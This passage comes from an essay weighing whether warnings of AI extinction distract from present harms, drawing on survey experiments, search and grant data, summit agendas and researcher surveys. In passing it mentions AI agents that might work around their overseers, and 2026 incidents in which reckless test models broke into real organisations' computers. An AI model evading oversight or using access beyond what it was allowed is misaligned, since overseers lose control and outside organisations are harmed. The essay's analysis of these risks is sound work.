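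Lazar and Nelson also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, as some other advocates of a broader field want to do. One of these is Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who responded in February 2025 to the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) complained that the report confused safety with reliability. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help a government persecute people. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots train for surprises and receive live measurements. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can design safeguards for every setting in which people might use such a system. "Stuck" seems a little harsh, because, as Dobbe acknowledges, the report discussed competitive pressure and recommended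 methods from system safety. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because a capable AI agent might work around the people overseeing it, which a weather forecast cannot do.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). Under commercial pressure, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in ways pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and his colleagues think AI companies have similar weaknesses, including constant rush, a dislike of bad news and safety rituals that nobody has shown to work. They recommend senior safety staff and rewards for habitual critics.

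Like Huw Price, Kroll and colleagues discuss the *Challenger* disaster, but they draw a nearly opposite conclusion about extinction. Price took the disaster as a reason to listen to experts who raise alarms. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from "hypothetical future inventions", especially when these draw attention away from real systems. This fits awkwardly with their own evidence, because they blame some disasters on a limited imagination about what could go wrong, and refusing to consider future systems would limit it further.

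### Obedient to whom?

The main objection to Lazar and Nelson is that better institutions do not by themselves make a capable system do what anyone intends. Häggström was not answering them, but his argument supports this objection. He argues that a superintelligent system could pursue almost any goal, that few possible goals put human welfare first, and that in 2024 nobody had a convincing plan for giving such a system the right ones. A country might have honest auditors, strict liability and citizens' assemblies, and its engineers might still not know how to train a system that reliably obeys its rules.

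Advocates of the sociotechnical approach can reply that technical success does not settle whose intentions count. As *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) puts it, fidelity to an operator's intent "does not guarantee alignment with public values". Engineers often decide whose intentions count without much thought. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviews research that claims to take the social side seriously, and finds 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints. The social part of these papers is typically a list of harmful requests and a scoring scheme. Researchers often take these standards from older datasets without checking whether they suit a different population.

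The objection and the reply are compatible, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show why both matter. Alignment failed, but so did management, because the people running the tests had left some models able to reach real organisations' computers. Better management might have prevented the damage even if the models had been just as reckless.

While a technical problem remains unsolved, institutions can also stop companies from building or releasing systems that nobody knows how to control. Häggström reports that by 2024 many people in AI safety had come to think that alignment research was no longer enough and that progress in AI might have to slow down. Slowing it down would take laws, inspectors and agreements between governments rather than better training methods.

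## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors wrote as though extinction talk plainly drew attention from present harms. Checking this requires deciding whose attention matters. Members of the public might worry less about biased hiring software after hearing about extinction. A foundation might drop its grants for work on bias to fund work on superintelligence, or a legislature might fail to finish a privacy bill because hearings on rogue AI took up its time. To identify any of these effects, we would need to know what people would have thought, funded or passed if nobody had raised the alarm, which nobody can observe directly. Alarm about extinction could also help, as Häggström notes, by bringing more attention and money to AI's consequences in general.

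### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, having registered their hypotheses in advance. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ only in content. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the three studies, participants judged how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

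Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This was true even of those who had just read about catastrophe. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The rise in the third study was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

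One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The third study, which was larger, found no such fall, but all its participants were American, whereas half of those in the second study were British, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but in the text they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits the results better. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically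 occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

An earlier, much smaller experiment points the same way. Friedrich (2023) surveyed 82 people and found that those who answered questions about AI safety first gave more support to policies against AI bias. A summary of the study appears on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

Reading five headlines once is very different from living through months of coverage. A questionnaire about bias also reminds people of bias, whereas critics fear that present harms will be overlooked when nobody mentions them. And survey participants can worry about everything at once, but editors, committee chairs and grant officers have to choose because their pages, hours and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction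 claim, but likewise notes that they leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

### Searches and grants after spring 2023

Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and said he stood closer to the safety camp, examined the distraction claim in December 2023. He looked at five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each was weak alone, but that together they gave some reason to doubt the claim.

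Grunewald analysed search data from January 2022 onwards using a simple causal model, in which general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and present harms, and interest in existential risk may also directly affect interest in present harms. He estimated this direct effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series usually varies. For a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk, he estimated that interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero, although the one for "AI ethics" was slightly negative. Extinction talk may have slowed the growth in searches for copyright, but they still rose overall after the spring of 2023.

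Grunewald admits that the model probably leaves out other causes. For example, a lawsuit against an AI company could raise interest in copyright during a week when extinction was out of the news, and the model would wrongly show the two subjects competing. The evidence about individual critics is also ambiguous. The model linked a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk to a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender, yet searches for her were slightly lower after the warnings than in the months before them. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings. Some of this new audience may have come for the quarrel about doomsday and learned little about the harms these critics study.

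Some funding for work on present harms grew after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period. Grants have continued since. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute's research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the same amount for the Center for Democracy and Technology's work on civil rights.

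These sums rule out the most alarming possibility, that funding for work on present harms collapsed. They do not show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. ChatGPT made all of AI more prominent in 2023, and foundations might have given these groups even more if extinction risk had not competed for funding.

Grunewald was less sure about the comparison with environmentalism. People who reject the distraction claim sometimes point out that hardly anyone accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. He suspected this is because very few environmentalists dismiss the more speculative dangers of climate change, whereas many people who work on AI's present harms do dismiss extinction. If so, the lack of complaints is weak evidence about whether one cause takes attention from another.

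### Summits and laws

Grunewald's main evidence about policy was President Biden's executive order. He also listed bipartisan bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. But he conceded that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was evidence against his view. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had explained that national governments and existing international processes were best placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is sensible if they do deal with them. But a summit is a rare chance to get many governments to attend to AI at once, and this one's agenda is the clearest example of what the critics feared.

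Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, after international meetings in 2023 and 2024 had concentrated on safety. This shift does not show that present harms got more time, since governments could equally have devoted it to attracting investment. Using Paris to test the distraction claim would require comparing how much time each summit gave to subjects like bias and privacy.

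Some legislators have also made the distraction claim. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It listed cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term dangers. The Lords thought distraction was possible, but their warning doesn't show that it had happened.

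Narayanan, who wrote the May 2023 essay on extinction with Lazar and Howard, has changed his mind about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong, and that he had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which they had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the claim had failed for the coalitions too, because since the executive order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, not a measurement, but he had previously argued the opposite.

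A systematic count would be better evidence than a few summits and orders. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents, from 1 to 3, on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could use such scores to see whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of dangerous capabilities rose. But the collection usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, which would make present harms look more neglected than they are. A law against discrimination in hiring can apply to an employer's software without mentioning AI, while few older laws cover a system that escapes its makers' control.

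### What worries AI researchers

*Nature*'s editors also complained that a narrow group dominated the discussion of AI's risks. If so, researchers at large might have different worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, included Jack Stilgoe, who had complained in *Science* that AI safety took up all the attention. Of the 3,718 people who answered in their own words, only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse with 10, misinformation with 9 and jobs with 7.

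The 3 per cent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent), and some of these answers must have concerned much the same danger. Adding them all to existential risk still gives a small minority, 12 per cent at most, since one answer could count in up to three categories. But with about fifty categories, few worries could score highly. Bias got 4.5 per cent and privacy 4 per cent, which doesn't show that AI researchers think them unimportant.

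*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, gives a different impression. It questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The median probability given for future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent, so half the respondents gave at least that. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10 per cent. Jan Brauner, one of the senior authors, had helped to draft the extinction statement, so each survey team included someone with a public position in the dispute.

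| | O’Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June–July 2024 | Autumn 2023 |
| Researchers invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Began the survey | 7.6% | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| What they asked | Greatest single worry about AI | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Result | About 3% named existential risk | Half gave 5% or more |

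The results are compatible, because a person can think that a disaster has a one-in-20 chance of happening and still worry most about something nearer or more likely. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also rated how much concern eleven other possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, and 86 per cent of those who answered thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven. More than half of the researchers who answered a question about alignment called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Few researchers therefore see extinction as the main thing wrong with AI, though about half consider it a serious possibility, if their stated probabilities reflect what they believe.

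Huw Price's rule implies that a 5 per cent chance of losing everybody should outweigh almost any other danger, yet few researchers put extinction first. They may not rank their worries by expected loss, or they may be using 5 per cent loosely to mean "unlikely but possible". Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some other rare events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, as far as she knows, and that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher probabilities. She accepts that the answers are rough, and that many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind rather than literal extinction.

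Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. They think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. The complaint about exclusion goes too far, because the survey also asked about false information and other everyday dangers, and half the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction.

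Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes other critics of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to assume a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate concern. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that AI Impacts had recruited from six leading publication venues but not from the main AI ethics conferences. Grace's best reply to the worry about sceptics declining is that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. Keen believers in AI risk therefore did not produce the result on their own.

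Grace in turn complains that the London team had a response rate of only 4 per cent, excluded a fifth of its completed surveys and reported no effort to measure whether respondents were typical. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent. Both figures are correct. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, about 4 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts reports 15 per cent for its own survey, counting everyone who answered any question, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 per cent. Its rate was still about twice as high, perhaps because it paid participants. A low response rate does not prove that a result is wrong, but O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

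A newer study let experts rate every risk separately instead of choosing one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts expected the most severe harm within five years from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions were taken. The panel was not a random sample of researchers, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. But their top five risks include concerns from both sides, and they thought that even a familiar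 present harm like false information could become catastrophic.
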